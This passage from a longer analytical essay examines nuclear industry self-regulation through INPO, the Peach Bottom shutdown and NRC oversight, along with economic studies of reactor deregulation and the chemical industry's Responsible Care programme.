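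The NRC's warnings did not work either. *Enforcement History*, a memorandum by the NRC official Gallo, lists serious enforcement actions against Peach Bottom going back to April 1981. In June 1986 the agency fined the company $200,000 over errors by its licensed operators and complained of complacency. The company ignored both its peers and the NRC until the NRC stopped it from operating, so Peach Bottom does not show that a government agency's advice is more persuasive than a peer's.

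Neither body uncovered the worst of the misconduct. In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric and put one on each shift to make the operators more professional. The engineers saw operators sleeping on duty and told the company's managers. When nothing improved, they told the NRC. The agency ordered the shutdown because it "no longer had reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988).

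Worse details emerged in December 1987, when an INPO manager read the notes from Philadelphia Electric's own investigation, which the company had at first refused to show INPO. At least one witness described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Others mentioned video games, rubber-band fights and a quality inspector whom the operators had thrown out of the control room. These were allegations that the company had not analysed, but they involved many kinds of shift worker. INPO's peer inspectors had visited the plant the previous October and raised its rating, but the operators could have stayed awake for the two weeks they were being watched.

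The shutdown did not immediately reform the company. Its first recovery plan, in August 1987, blamed badly behaved operators. Pate told a board committee that the real problem was at headquarters and that any improvements were unlikely to last. The NRC's commissioners reached a similar view in September, and its chairman, Lando Zech, delivered what a spokesman called "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give" (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987)). Eight months after the shutdown order, INPO was still finding problems at every level.

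Pate's letter of January 1988 was far harsher than his earlier ones. He called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and pointed out that the company had punished operators and plant managers but nobody at headquarters. He also asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, to the plant's co-owners and to the head of the NRC. Within weeks the president of Philadelphia Electric resigned, and in April its chief executive retired. TMIA, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety in Pennsylvania, attributes both departures to INPO's criticism.

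This ending partly supports INPO's defenders. The NRC had closed the plant, but INPO's letter probably did more than any fine to remove the company's top executives. The letter mattered so much, though, because the company could not sell power from Peach Bottom until the NRC was satisfied. The NRC told Congress in 1988 that it first expected substantial changes "at all levels" of the company (NRC). In 1986, before the shutdown, the letter's author had given the same executives a similar diagnosis, and they had kept their jobs.

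The cost of the shutdown helps to explain the difference. TMIA's chronology cites estimates of $250 million to $300 million for the shutdown, which lasted until April 1989 for the first reactor. That is at least 200 times the $1.25 million fine that the NRC also proposed. INPO had no comparable sanction of its own. Wallace says that pressure from INPO can lead a utility to shut a plant, and it may have done so elsewhere, but it did not at Peach Bottom.

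Philadelphia Electric had agreed in November 1984 to let its insurer, NEIL, see every INPO evaluation as a condition of cover, so NEIL should have known about the rating of 5. Pate's chronology lists no action by NEIL before the shutdown. NEIL may have raised the premium, but if so, the increase did not change how the company ran the plant.

### A good record with two possible authors

American reactors performed much better after INPO's founding. In the 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have generated at full power all year (its capacity factor). By 2011, according to Wallace, it produced 91 per cent. Over the same period, automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical plant fell from about seven a year to none, and workers' exposure to radiation fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

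Every American plant came under INPO and a stricter NRC at about the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO. There were no plants that belonged to INPO without answering to the NRC, or the reverse, for researchers to compare. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) mentions research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A model can show how INPO might have produced the improvement, but it cannot replace that comparison. Even Devanney, who thinks very highly of INPO, attributes much of the rise in output during the 1980s to growing demand for electricity, which gave owners more reason to run plants they had built too early.

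These figures are partly a measure of safety, since a plant that runs without interruption is probably in good order and each emergency shutdown puts some strain on equipment and staff. But they are a poor guide to faults that nobody has noticed. Davis-Besse belonged to an INPO member too, and peer inspections did not stop acid from eating through its reactor vessel.

The clearest improvements were also profitable. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $30 per megawatt-hour, raising the capacity factor from 63 to 91 per cent would bring in about $74 million more a year. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. At that price, seven shutdowns a year would cost $70 million, though the two figures overlap because part of the cost of a shutdown is lost output. Utilities therefore had good reason to want these gains once someone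 had shown them how to get them. INPO's help was useful, since utilities had been failing to adopt even precautions that paid for themselves, but these gains are weaker evidence that it could make them keep precautions that didn't.

### Better than the regulator, or dependent on it

Devanney believes that the NRC "could disappear tomorrow" without harming how plants operate. He argues that INPO's inspectors have run reactors themselves, and that their employers will have to pay if the inspectors miss something. He describes the NRC's inspectors as preoccupied with paperwork. He tells of a university reactor manager who used to put an obvious, harmless mistake in his documents before each NRC visit so that the inspector would have something to find. The manager worried much more about his insurer's inspectors.

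That reactor was not in INPO, and Devanney got the story from one unnamed manager. But two NRC officials, who have less reason to make his general point, support part of it. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". At a conference in March 2026, the agency's executive director, Michael King, said that INPO had sometimes noticed a plant's decline before the NRC did, because a plant can get worse for a while without breaking a rule (NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026)). Peach Bottom fits that pattern fairly well.

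But finding a problem doesn't force anyone to fix it, and Devanney doesn't explain who would have closed Peach Bottom. His answer might be the insurers. He would like to repeal Price-Anderson and have competing inspection firms report directly to insurance companies, much as ships' insurers rely on independent surveyors. He thinks INPO has become a bloated monopoly controlled by big utilities that don't want to help new competitors, and that it pursues safety regardless of cost. An insurer free to cancel a policy could put real pressure on an operator. But in 1986 an insurer with access to the plant's rating, the worst possible, seems to have let it keep running. Devanney's insurers would also still face the liability gap, since nobody could insure an operator for the full cost of the worst accident.

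INPO's leaders do not share his confidence in self-regulation. Ellis wrote that it is "not perfect and not sufficient". Robert Willard, who was running INPO in 2026, said at the March conference that "we believe in a strong, independent regulator" and that having one benefits the industry. The oil spill commission looked at several industries and also concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it. Willard and Ellis might be expected to flatter a regulator with power over their members, but as INPO's presidents they would also have more reason than anyone to say that it could do without the NRC, if that were true.

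Much of what looks voluntary about INPO also depends on the law. Utilities share the cost of accidents because Congress made them, and they need INPO's accreditation partly because the NRC has a training rule. The fear that brought them together in 1979 was largely about what the government might do next. We therefore cannot learn from INPO how well an industry would police itself without laws, but it is much better evidence that an industry can add something to the law.

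### What outsiders cannot see

INPO does not publish its ratings. Its officials gave GAO several reasons in 1991. Plant staff would be less frank if their admissions might appear in a newspaper. A utility under public criticism would become defensive and concentrate on meeting its legal duties instead of trying to exceed them. Members would also start to see INPO as a second regulator and treat it with the same caution as the first.

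The first of these is quite persuasive, because an inspector who wants a shift supervisor to admit that he doesn't understand a valve has to offer some protection. The second fits less well with the one case we can examine closely. Philadelphia Electric was already defensive while INPO's criticism was secret, and its executives left only after a letter from INPO had reached people outside the company.

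Because INPO's ratings were secret, someone living near Peach Bottom in 1986 could not have known that the industry's own experts had put the plant in their lowest category. GAO also found that INPO's confidential reports had led the NRC to withhold some of its own warnings from the public. The NRC was issuing about 90 public notices a year about possible safety problems, but in about 12 cases over two years it dropped a notice because INPO had sent the utilities a confidential report on the same subject. One of these cases concerned relief valves with the wrong settings at three plants. The operators got the warning, so safety may not have suffered, but the public did not learn that the NRC thought other plants might have the same fault. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already reported the problem to the utilities.

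The NRC itself had only partial access to INPO's evaluations. Until August 1990 its inspectors at each plant could largely decide whether to read the evaluations. After that they had to read them but could not keep copies or use them as grounds for enforcement. The agency relied on its own inspections to find anything important. Willard admitted in 2026 that INPO had not been "very transparent" with the regulator 13 years earlier and said it had since become much more so.

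INPO is hard to judge because confidentiality can hide both its successes and its failures. If it has privately persuaded utilities to fix dangerous plants, outsiders will not have heard about it, whereas Peach Bottom became famous because this approach failed. Anyone who assesses INPO from public documents is therefore likely to underestimate its successes. But confidentiality could also hide plants where INPO gave a bad rating, nothing changed and no whistleblower called the NRC.

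### WANO

Reactor operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989 in response to Chernobyl. It uses a similar method of peer reviews and shared reports, but its members are in many countries and no single regulator has authority over them all. A plant with a poor review answers to its national authorities, which may be as strict as the NRC or as deferential to operators as Japan's were before 2011. TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima plant, was a WANO member when the tsunami struck that year.

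WANO works through regional centres, including ones in Atlanta, Paris and Moscow. INPO runs the American side and lends staff to the other centres. Place told Gallier that INPO lends them staff largely to reduce the danger that a badly run plant abroad will hurt the plants in its own region. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, several utilities left the Moscow centre for the one in Paris, which suddenly had many more plants to look after.

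Willard says that plants in the Atlanta centre's region perform best of the four regions, mainly because of the American ones. He is vice-chairman of that centre, so he is not neutral. If he is right, the difference could be because peer inspection works best alongside a strong regulator, but it could also be because INPO has more money and ten more years of practice.

### Newcomers in 2026

For most of its history INPO dealt with a stable group of utilities that all remembered Three Mile Island. By 2026 dozens of companies, many backed by Silicon Valley investors, wanted to build new kinds of reactor. The Department of Energy had chosen some of these companies for a pilot programme, and President Trump wanted reactors in the programme to sustain a chain reaction by 4 July.

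In April, Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in the pilot, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. When he asked the others about their plans, Oklo said it hoped to join as early as that year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join but would not commit. Two companies replied without answering the question, and two did not reply. An adviser to Aalo said it was "too early for us to fully commit", because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

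These replies don't show a broad rejection of INPO. The supplier programme is for companies that design reactors, and a start-up with no plant has no operators for INPO to inspect. INPO had 11 suppliers in the programme, including several newcomers outside the pilot, and had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies. Aalo's answer reverses the order people usually expect, because the company wanted to know what the government would require before deciding how much to do voluntarily.

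Still, the start-ups have less reason to join than the utilities had. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers have not experienced the gains in reliability that INPO brought to existing plants and tend to see it as more bureaucracy. They are also competing to sell new reactors, and may not want a rival's engineer to see the flaws in their designs. INPO's old members could discuss their problems openly because their reactors were much alike and they sold electricity in different regions. Gallier reports that INPO had hardly spoken to some developers of very small reactors and had not decided on its role in the federal pilot.

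Meanwhile the NRC was planning to inspect existing plants less often. Nieh justified the plan by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and King told the March conference that the proposed changes largely reflected years of good performance. Nieh has worked at the NRC, a utility and INPO, and he thinks this helps him judge what the agency can safely stop doing. He recalled finding nearly a million dollars' worth of work at his utility that answered inspectors' questions but corrected no violation, money that might well have done more for safety elsewhere.

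The NRC has cut back in this way before. In 1981 it sent special teams to examine the management of ten plants. In 1982 it reduced the number to between three and six a year because INPO had begun similar but more thorough reviews. Taken by itself, the decision was reasonable, since GAO found no evidence that the NRC relied on INPO in place of its ordinary inspections. The 2026 plan goes further because it concerns the ordinary inspections.

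The argument for it has a weak point, because the good performance that Nieh and King cite comes entirely from plants under regular NRC inspection and so doesn't show how the same plants would perform with less. Maria Korsnick, who heads the industry's lobbying group, said at the conference that utilities could do more of their own checks where the NRC did fewer. The Union of Concerned Scientists had objected to an earlier proposal of that kind, in comments to the NRC, because the agency's engineering inspections look specifically for hidden faults. Davis-Besse suggests that this objection is serious, since the company there had looked at its own reactor vessel for years and explained away what it saw.

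This change could hurt INPO as well as the public. INPO's criticism mattered at Peach Bottom because the NRC had already closed the plant and had to agree before it reopened. If the NRC becomes less willing to close plants or keep them closed, chief executives will have less to fear from a low INPO rating. The two bodies already present the country's safety record together, and INPO wrote part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

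### The conditions behind INPO's success

In a 2015 talk subtitled "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?", Ellis pointed to a single crisis that changed the whole industry, utilities that mostly did not compete, nearly identical technology and no trade secrets. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* adds that antitrust law is less of a worry for regulated utilities than for oil companies that want to act together. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* mentions that the industry depends completely on government permission to operate. INPO's history suggests it also mattered that operators had a financial stake in one another's accidents and that many of INPO's improvements made money.

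| Condition | Utilities in INPO | Reactor start-ups in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis that everyone shared | Three Mile Island hurt every owner | Most have never built a reactor |
| Little competition between members | Utilities mostly served separate regions | Developers compete for investors and customers |
| Similar equipment and few secrets | Engineers could learn directly from one another's plants | Each developer has its own design to protect |
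| A financial stake in one another's accidents | The Price-Anderson Act and a jointly sponsored insurer | Insurers may refer to INPO's standards when setting terms |
| Precautions that also raise output | Fewer shutdowns meant more electricity to sell | Most have no plant in operation yet |
| A regulator that can stop the activity | The NRC closed Peach Bottom for two years | The NRC is still defining its oversight of small reactors |

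One case cannot show which of these conditions an industry could do without, but Peach Bottom offers a clue. The first five were present there when INPO delivered its warning in December 1984. The plant's operator had lived through the Three Mile Island accident in its own state. It faced little competition, ran a common type of reactor, shared the cost of other companies' accidents and stood to earn more from a plant that worked properly. It still ignored INPO for 27 months, until the NRC used the sixth condition and ordered the plant to shut down.

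## Plant records: nuclear safety under competition and under inspection

American reactors became more reliable after 1979, but INPO and a stricter NRC affected every plant at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A later change is easier to study because it reached only about half the plants. Until the late 1990s, most American reactors belonged to utilities, and state commissions set those utilities' prices based on their costs. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices.

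Some officials expected the new owners to spend less on safety. In April 1996 the NRC's chair, Shirley Ann Jackson, warned that competition could create pressure to cut spending "to the point that safety is compromised". Her warning appears in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a report by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight (POGO).

### Before and after the sales

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, by the economist Hausman (2014), is the main test of that fear. She used a method called difference-in-differences to compare reactors that were sold with reactors that stayed with price-regulated utilities. In an invented example, the sold reactors average 1.0 emergency shutdowns a year before the sale and 0.6 afterwards, while the unsold ones go from 1.0 to 0.8 over the same years. The method treats a fall of 0.2 as the national trend and attributes the other 0.2 to the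 sale. It assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales. Nobody assigned reactors to new owners at random, as researchers have done with safety inspections in some other industries, but Hausman adjusted for differences in the plants' size and technology.

Hausman looked at four measures of safety: initiating events (unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction), fires, the NRC's more serious enforcement actions, and the radiation that workers received. All four fell at the sold plants relative to the others. The estimates are imprecise because even minor accidents are infrequent, but she found similar results in several versions of the analysis.

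Some of the four measures are more informative than others. A company can hardly hide an emergency shutdown, whereas enforcement actions depend on what inspectors look for. Workers receive much of their radiation while a reactor is shut for refuelling and repairs, so their exposure can fall simply because the work takes less time.

Davis and Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) found that competition and the mergers that came with it were associated with a 10 per cent improvement in operating performance, mainly because shutdowns became shorter. An earlier version valued the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year. NBER's summary of their work, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (2011), gives the gain as 10 percentage points instead. The difference is small, since a 10 per cent improvement is 8 points for a plant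 running at 80 per cent of its capacity. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) also found the gain in output, using more years of data.

So the sold reactors ran for more hours, which gave them more time in which to malfunction, and yet they apparently had fewer malfunctions.

### Why a shutdown can be a reason for care

Hausman's explanation is that a reactor costs a lot to build but little to run, so its owner loses a great deal of profit whenever it shuts down. A company that sells at market prices bears that loss itself, while a utility whose prices are based on its costs may be able to pass some of the loss on to customers, and so has less reason to prevent it.

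A hypothetical plant shows how far this incentive goes. A 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity at $30 per megawatt-hour and saves $5 per megawatt-hour when it is idle, so a ten-day shutdown costs its owner $6 million. Two parts need repairs that cost $1 million each. One is a pump that runs every day and, if left unrepaired, has a 30 per cent chance of causing a ten-day shutdown. The other is a valve in the emergency cooling system, which is needed only in an accident. Repairing the valve cuts the chance of a meltdown by 1 in 50,000. A meltdown would do $100 billion of harm, but the owner can lose only $5 billion. If there is a regulator, its inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding the faulty valve and closing the plant for ten days.

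| What the owner expects to save by making the repair | Pump | Emergency valve |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at $30, no inspector | $1.8m | $0.1m |
| Electricity at $30, with an inspector | $1.8m | $1.3m |
| Electricity at $20, with an inspector | $1.1m | $0.8m |

The owner will repair the pump in every case, but will repair the valve only when an inspector might close the plant and electricity is expensive enough for a closure to be a serious loss. Society should want the valve repaired every time, because the repair prevents $2 million of expected harm. Competition helps in the second row because it increases the money the owner would lose if the regulator closed the plant.

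Hausman writes that her explanation depends on a strong regulator that can shut down unsafe plants, and that the result might not hold if safety rules became less strict. She adds that limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to be careful. She also expects the incentive to operate safely to weaken at a plant that is about to close, since its owner has few future profits to protect. The NRC licensed and inspected every reactor in her comparison, so her study tests how competition affects a regulated industry and cannot show what the same companies would have done without the NRC.

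Even with NRC oversight, the cost of a shutdown has often failed to make owners careful enough. *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, counts 51 shutdowns of more than a year at 41 American reactors. It blames owners for not finding and fixing problems promptly, and the NRC for not noticing. At the hypothetical plant's prices, a year's shutdown would cost about $219 million. Owners had a strong financial reason to avoid that, but they could still misjudge the condition of their plants, as FirstEnergy did at Davis-Besse.

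### Did safety really improve?

The improvement in safety is less certain than the improvement in output. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they considered errors in its method and data. The effect of the sales became much smaller and less statistically significant. When they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only the years before 2008, it was no longer statistically significant. Hausman published a reply the same year.

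An effect that depends on two years of data is weak evidence that competition makes reactors safer. Jackson had feared that the sales would make them more dangerous, but Lei and Tsai did not find that they did. The safest conclusion is that nobody has detected a deterioration in these records, though with events this rare, a small one could easily go unnoticed.

Competition also may not have caused whatever improvement there was. As utilities sold their reactors, a few companies bought many of them, and by about 2011 the three largest controlled a third of American nuclear capacity. A company with a dozen reactors can move its best managers and repair crews from one to another, which a utility with a single plant cannot do. Some evidence from coal power suggests that a change of management can be enough to reduce outages. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) describes research on Indian states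 that transferred their coal-fired plants to separate state-owned generating companies, after which unplanned outages fell by 25 per cent.

Market prices affected when owners did maintenance. Karney (2012) studied American reactors from 2001 to 2008 on very hot days, when demand for electricity is high. At reactors that sold at market prices, each degree Fahrenheit above 95 reduced the chance of running below full power that day by about 0.1 percentage points. The owners were waiting until demand was lower to do work that would have cut output. At 105 degrees the difference is only about one percentage point, and a delay of a few days is sensible if the work can safely wait. But it is still production pressure, which also led FirstEnergy to ask for three more months before inspecting its cracked nozzles.

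### Small events and rare disasters

Hausman could not measure the risk she calls most important, that of a catastrophe. She presumed that plants with more minor events also have a higher chance of a major one. There is good reason to expect some connection. Three Mile Island began with an ordinary malfunction, when pumps stopped, and a plant with fewer such malfunctions has fewer that could lead to a disaster.

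But a malfunction becomes a disaster only if the safety systems fail to contain it, so the yearly chance of a disaster is roughly the number of malfunctions per year multiplied by the chance of that failure. Suppose a new owner looks after the equipment that runs every day but neglects the equipment that stands idle. If malfunctions fall by 20 per cent but the safety systems become twice as likely to fail, the risk of a disaster rises by 60 per cent (0.8 × 2 = 1.6), even though the plant's record improves. Nothing in these studies suggests that owners did this, but the emergency valve in the example above shows why they might.

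Counting disasters would not answer the question either, because they are so rare that even a tenfold rise in risk could easily go unnoticed at fifty reactors over ten years.

### What inspectors find and what they miss

Another problem with violation records is that they depend on the inspector as well as the plant. Suppose one plant commits 10 violations and its inspector finds 80 per cent of them, while another commits 20 and its inspector finds 30 per cent. The first plant would have 8 violations on record and the second only 6, even though the second committed twice as many.

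Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, tried to correct for differences in detection using data from more than a thousand NRC inspections. His models estimate how often a plant breaks the rules, while allowing for violations that an inspector overlooked or that had been there since the previous visit. He could then compare plants by their tendency to break rules, and separately examine how detection rates varied. The correction depends on the model being right, which is hard to check because nobody has a list of the violations that every inspector missed. But without it, plants would appear to become less safe when a regulator hired better inspectors, because those inspectors would find more violations.

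The American figures from the 1980s are hard to interpret for this reason. GAO reported that the NRC found 12,170 safety violations in fiscal years 1981 to 1986, or about 2,000 a year. The Los Angeles Times article *Nation’s Nuclear Power Plants Average a Fine a Week in Safety Penalties* (1991) reported that the industry paid more than one fine a week from 1987 to 1991. NRC and industry officials said that conditions had improved over the decade, but the number of violations that led to fines stayed about the same each year. The officials may have been too optimistic, or the plants may have improved while the inspectors became stricter.

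Companies also decide what to report. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* examines French plants, where local commissions and the national regulator both monitor safety. Closer monitoring made managers comply better with the rules on declaring incidents, but did not significantly increase the care they took over safety. A rise in reported incidents at these plants therefore reflected more honest reporting, though anyone looking only at the number of incidents would have mistaken it for a decline in safety.

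Unplanned shutdowns are harder to conceal, and they became much less likely in the years after Three Mile Island. Economists can estimate this risk with a survival model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. For reactors, the model estimates the chance of an unplanned shutdown given how long the reactor has been running. The fall in risk followed a large investment in training. American utilities had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988, and they increased their training staff eightfold while the number of operating plants grew by two-thirds.

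The timing fits the view that stricter oversight, whether by the NRC or INPO, made plants more reliable, but financial pressure is another possible cause. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as the start of a sudden and lasting increase in NRC regulation. They also note that state commissions became more willing to stop utilities from charging customers for some of their operating costs. After 1979, utilities therefore faced tougher inspectors, critical peers and a greater risk of paying for their own mistakes.

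### Can more rules make a plant less safe?

In 1987, Elizabeth Nichols and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that the NRC's rules could do harm because the agency regulated parts one at a time and neglected how they affect one another. Their best example is the snubber, a device that stops pipes from shaking in an earthquake. One NRC inspector told them that "four snubbers have become 4,000 or 5,000 snubbers". Each one can fail and gets in the way of pipe inspections, and together they make the piping so rigid that ordinary heating and cooling puts more stress on it. A rule meant to protect a plant from a rare earthquake could therefore wear it out in daily use.

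Nichols and Wildavsky give several other examples. Frequent tests can wear out the diesel generators that a plant needs in an emergency. Filling the reactor building with nitrogen prevents hydrogen from burning, but workers then need breathing equipment to go in, so they inspect less. Detailed rules also overwhelm the people who enforce them. An NRC section chief who had to inspect two construction sites with 7,500 workers between them said in an interview with the pair that he could not have looked at even 1 per cent of the work. Nichols and Wildavsky wanted fewer detailed instructions and more performance standards, which set the level of safety a company must reach and let it choose how.

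These examples show that a safety rule can do harm, but Nichols and Wildavsky did not try to calculate whether the NRC's rules did more harm than good overall. In one of their cases, at the St. Lucie plant in Florida, the company proposed extra generator tests, and the NRC's staff decided against requiring them because of the wear they would cause. Nichols and Wildavsky also blame Chernobyl partly on testing, but they wrote before INSAG revised its account of the accident.

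The larger difficulty with performance standards is that a regulator can count snubbers but cannot observe whether a plant's yearly chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. Nichols and Wildavsky concede that the available calculations could not establish a plant's overall safety with certainty. A regulator that relies on such a calculation has to trust whoever did it, and Rasmussen's study had shown how much a careful calculation could miss. An inspector can see whether a company has followed a detailed rule, even if the rule is clumsy.

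Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, tested whether plants that received closer scrutiny were safer. He compared how long the regulator took to review each reactor's operating licence with how many safety incidents the reactor reported each month between 1984 and 2020, when every plant had to report by the same criteria. A 1 per cent longer review was associated with about 0.4 per cent fewer incidents. If that relationship holds for larger differences, a reactor whose review took twice as long would report about 24 per cent fewer incidents.

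Benson says he has not shown that long reviews caused the difference. He allowed for the reactors' age and technical features and for economic and political conditions, but owners who faced long reviews may have differed in ways he could not measure. Reviews took longer when a company had to amend its final safety report more often, which supports his case because it suggests that some of the time went on examining and changing the plant's safety arrangements. He also used reports of minor incidents, so his results have the same weakness as Hausman's. They are still some evidence that the extra scrutiny improved safety, though they don't show that it was worth the cost.

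Free-market critics make a stronger claim than Nichols and Wildavsky did. AIER (2026), a paper from the American Institute for Economic Research, says that federal safety standards led to "costly overdesign" and proposes considering market alternatives to federal rulebooks. Bradley (2026) would replace the NRC with INPO and end the legal cap on reactor owners' liability, which would narrow the liability gap without closing it. The studies of competition give Bradley's plan little support, because the sold reactors kept a good record under a regulator that could close them, and the plan would remove that regulator.

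### Known problems left open

POGO made nearly the opposite complaint in 1996, that the NRC let the industry leave known dangers uncorrected for years. It counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had not made, though the NRC had "resolved" some of these issues as far back as 1978. The NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority issues since 1984 without requiring changes. At 80 reactors, a material meant to protect essential equipment from fire was flammable. The industry arranged "fire watches" instead of replacing the material, though these could only detect a fire, not slow it down.

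POGO was campaigning for tougher regulation and chose its examples accordingly, but GAO had found a similar backlog nine years earlier. According to GAO, the NRC had 163 unresolved issues affecting groups of plants in December 1986 and considered 32 of them a significant risk to the public.

The NRC could reply that "resolved" had a published meaning, which covered issues the agency had studied before deciding, in writing, that no change was warranted. A regulator that investigates every plausible danger will find some less serious than they looked, and forcing owners to spend money on those would be the mistake that Nichols and Wildavsky describe. This is a fair defence of some of the 33 decisions. It is weaker for water hammer, a surge of pressure that can burst pipes. The NRC closed that issue in 1984 with no new requirement for operating plants, and POGO lists five later cases at the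 Watts Bar plant in Tennessee alone. The defence doesn't apply to improvements that the NRC had requested but plants had not made.

Both complaints may be true of the same agency. Inspectors who spend their days checking screws and welds have less time to pursue a difficult problem that affects sixty plants. Nichols and Wildavsky report that after a leak at the Indian Point plant in 1982, NRC officials admitted under questioning in Congress that they had completed only about 30 per cent of the required inspections.

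Ivan Selin, a former chairman of the NRC, put much of the blame for the delays on the industry, whose utilities inspected one another through INPO. In a speech that POGO reprints, he recalled that when the NRC raised doubts about motor-operated valves, the industry denied, without investigating, that there was a problem. The NRC had to spend its own time and money proving that there was one. By then the danger had been known for several years and nobody had corrected it.

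## Comparisons and field experiments in other industries

Every American utility with a reactor joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. They can make that comparison in the chemical industry, where some companies joined the industry's safety programme and many of their competitors did not. Two studies of other workplaces, one in India and one in California, come closer to a controlled test because the sites that would face a stricter check were chosen at random.

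### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked a poisonous gas that killed thousands of people. The disaster also hurt other chemical companies. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. In the late 1980s the industry's American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that Canadian producers had started, and made it a condition of membership.

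Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes did not specify how much safer or cleaner companies had to become. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote.

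King and Lenox tested whether members cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They could do this because federal law had required factories to report these emissions since 1987. Their data cover 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size making the same kind of product.

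The companies that joined were larger and better known than the others, and dirtier than similar companies. After joining, they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This result is not very secure, because it stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies. They also mention that members may have reported their emissions more honestly in 1990, which would make them look dirtier than they were. But no version of the analysis showed that membership helped.

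Toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over these years. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at no more than their earlier rate. Someone who looked only at members' records would still have seen steady progress and might have credited Responsible Care. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that the industry was getting cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

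### More pollution, fewer accidents

Simply comparing members with non-members is unreliable because companies chose whether to join. If the companies that find it hardest to cut pollution are the most likely to join, members will lag behind non-members even if the programme helps them. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied.

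Suppose local regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it must do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing about that plant has changed. Economists call the pressure in New Jersey an "instrumental variable". They can estimate the effect of membership by using only the differences in membership that come from such outside causes. The method fails if the outside cause affects the Louisiana plant in some other way. If Dow moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana, membership would look more harmful than it was.

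Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of that decline. The exact figure is somewhat doubtful, because an earlier version of their work, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no difference on average in most of its calculations and increases of 7 to 9 per cent in a few, though neither version found that members polluted less.

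Finger and Gamper-Rabindran got a very different result for accidents in a companion study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, also published in 2013. It covered 304 accidents that killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital, at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants had more accidents than others, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12, but they were also bigger and handled more dangerous materials. After adjusting for such differences and for companies' reasons for joining, the two economists estimated that the programme reduced accidents at members' plants by 69 per cent, to 1.32 per 100 plants from the 4.31 expected without it.

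That is a surprisingly large effect for a programme without penalties, and there is some reason to doubt its size. The result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, the loosest that economists normally accept, and the estimated effect on fatal accidents is not significant even at that level. For the kinds of accident that Responsible Care was meant to prevent, the model predicts 6.70 per 100 plants without the programme, which is more than the 4.31 it predicts for accidents of every kind. The second figure should include the first, so at least one of them must be badly wrong. When the economists matched members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, the estimated reduction fell from 2.99 accidents per 100 plants to 0.66. Responsible Care probably did prevent some accidents in its early years, but nobody can say confidently how many.

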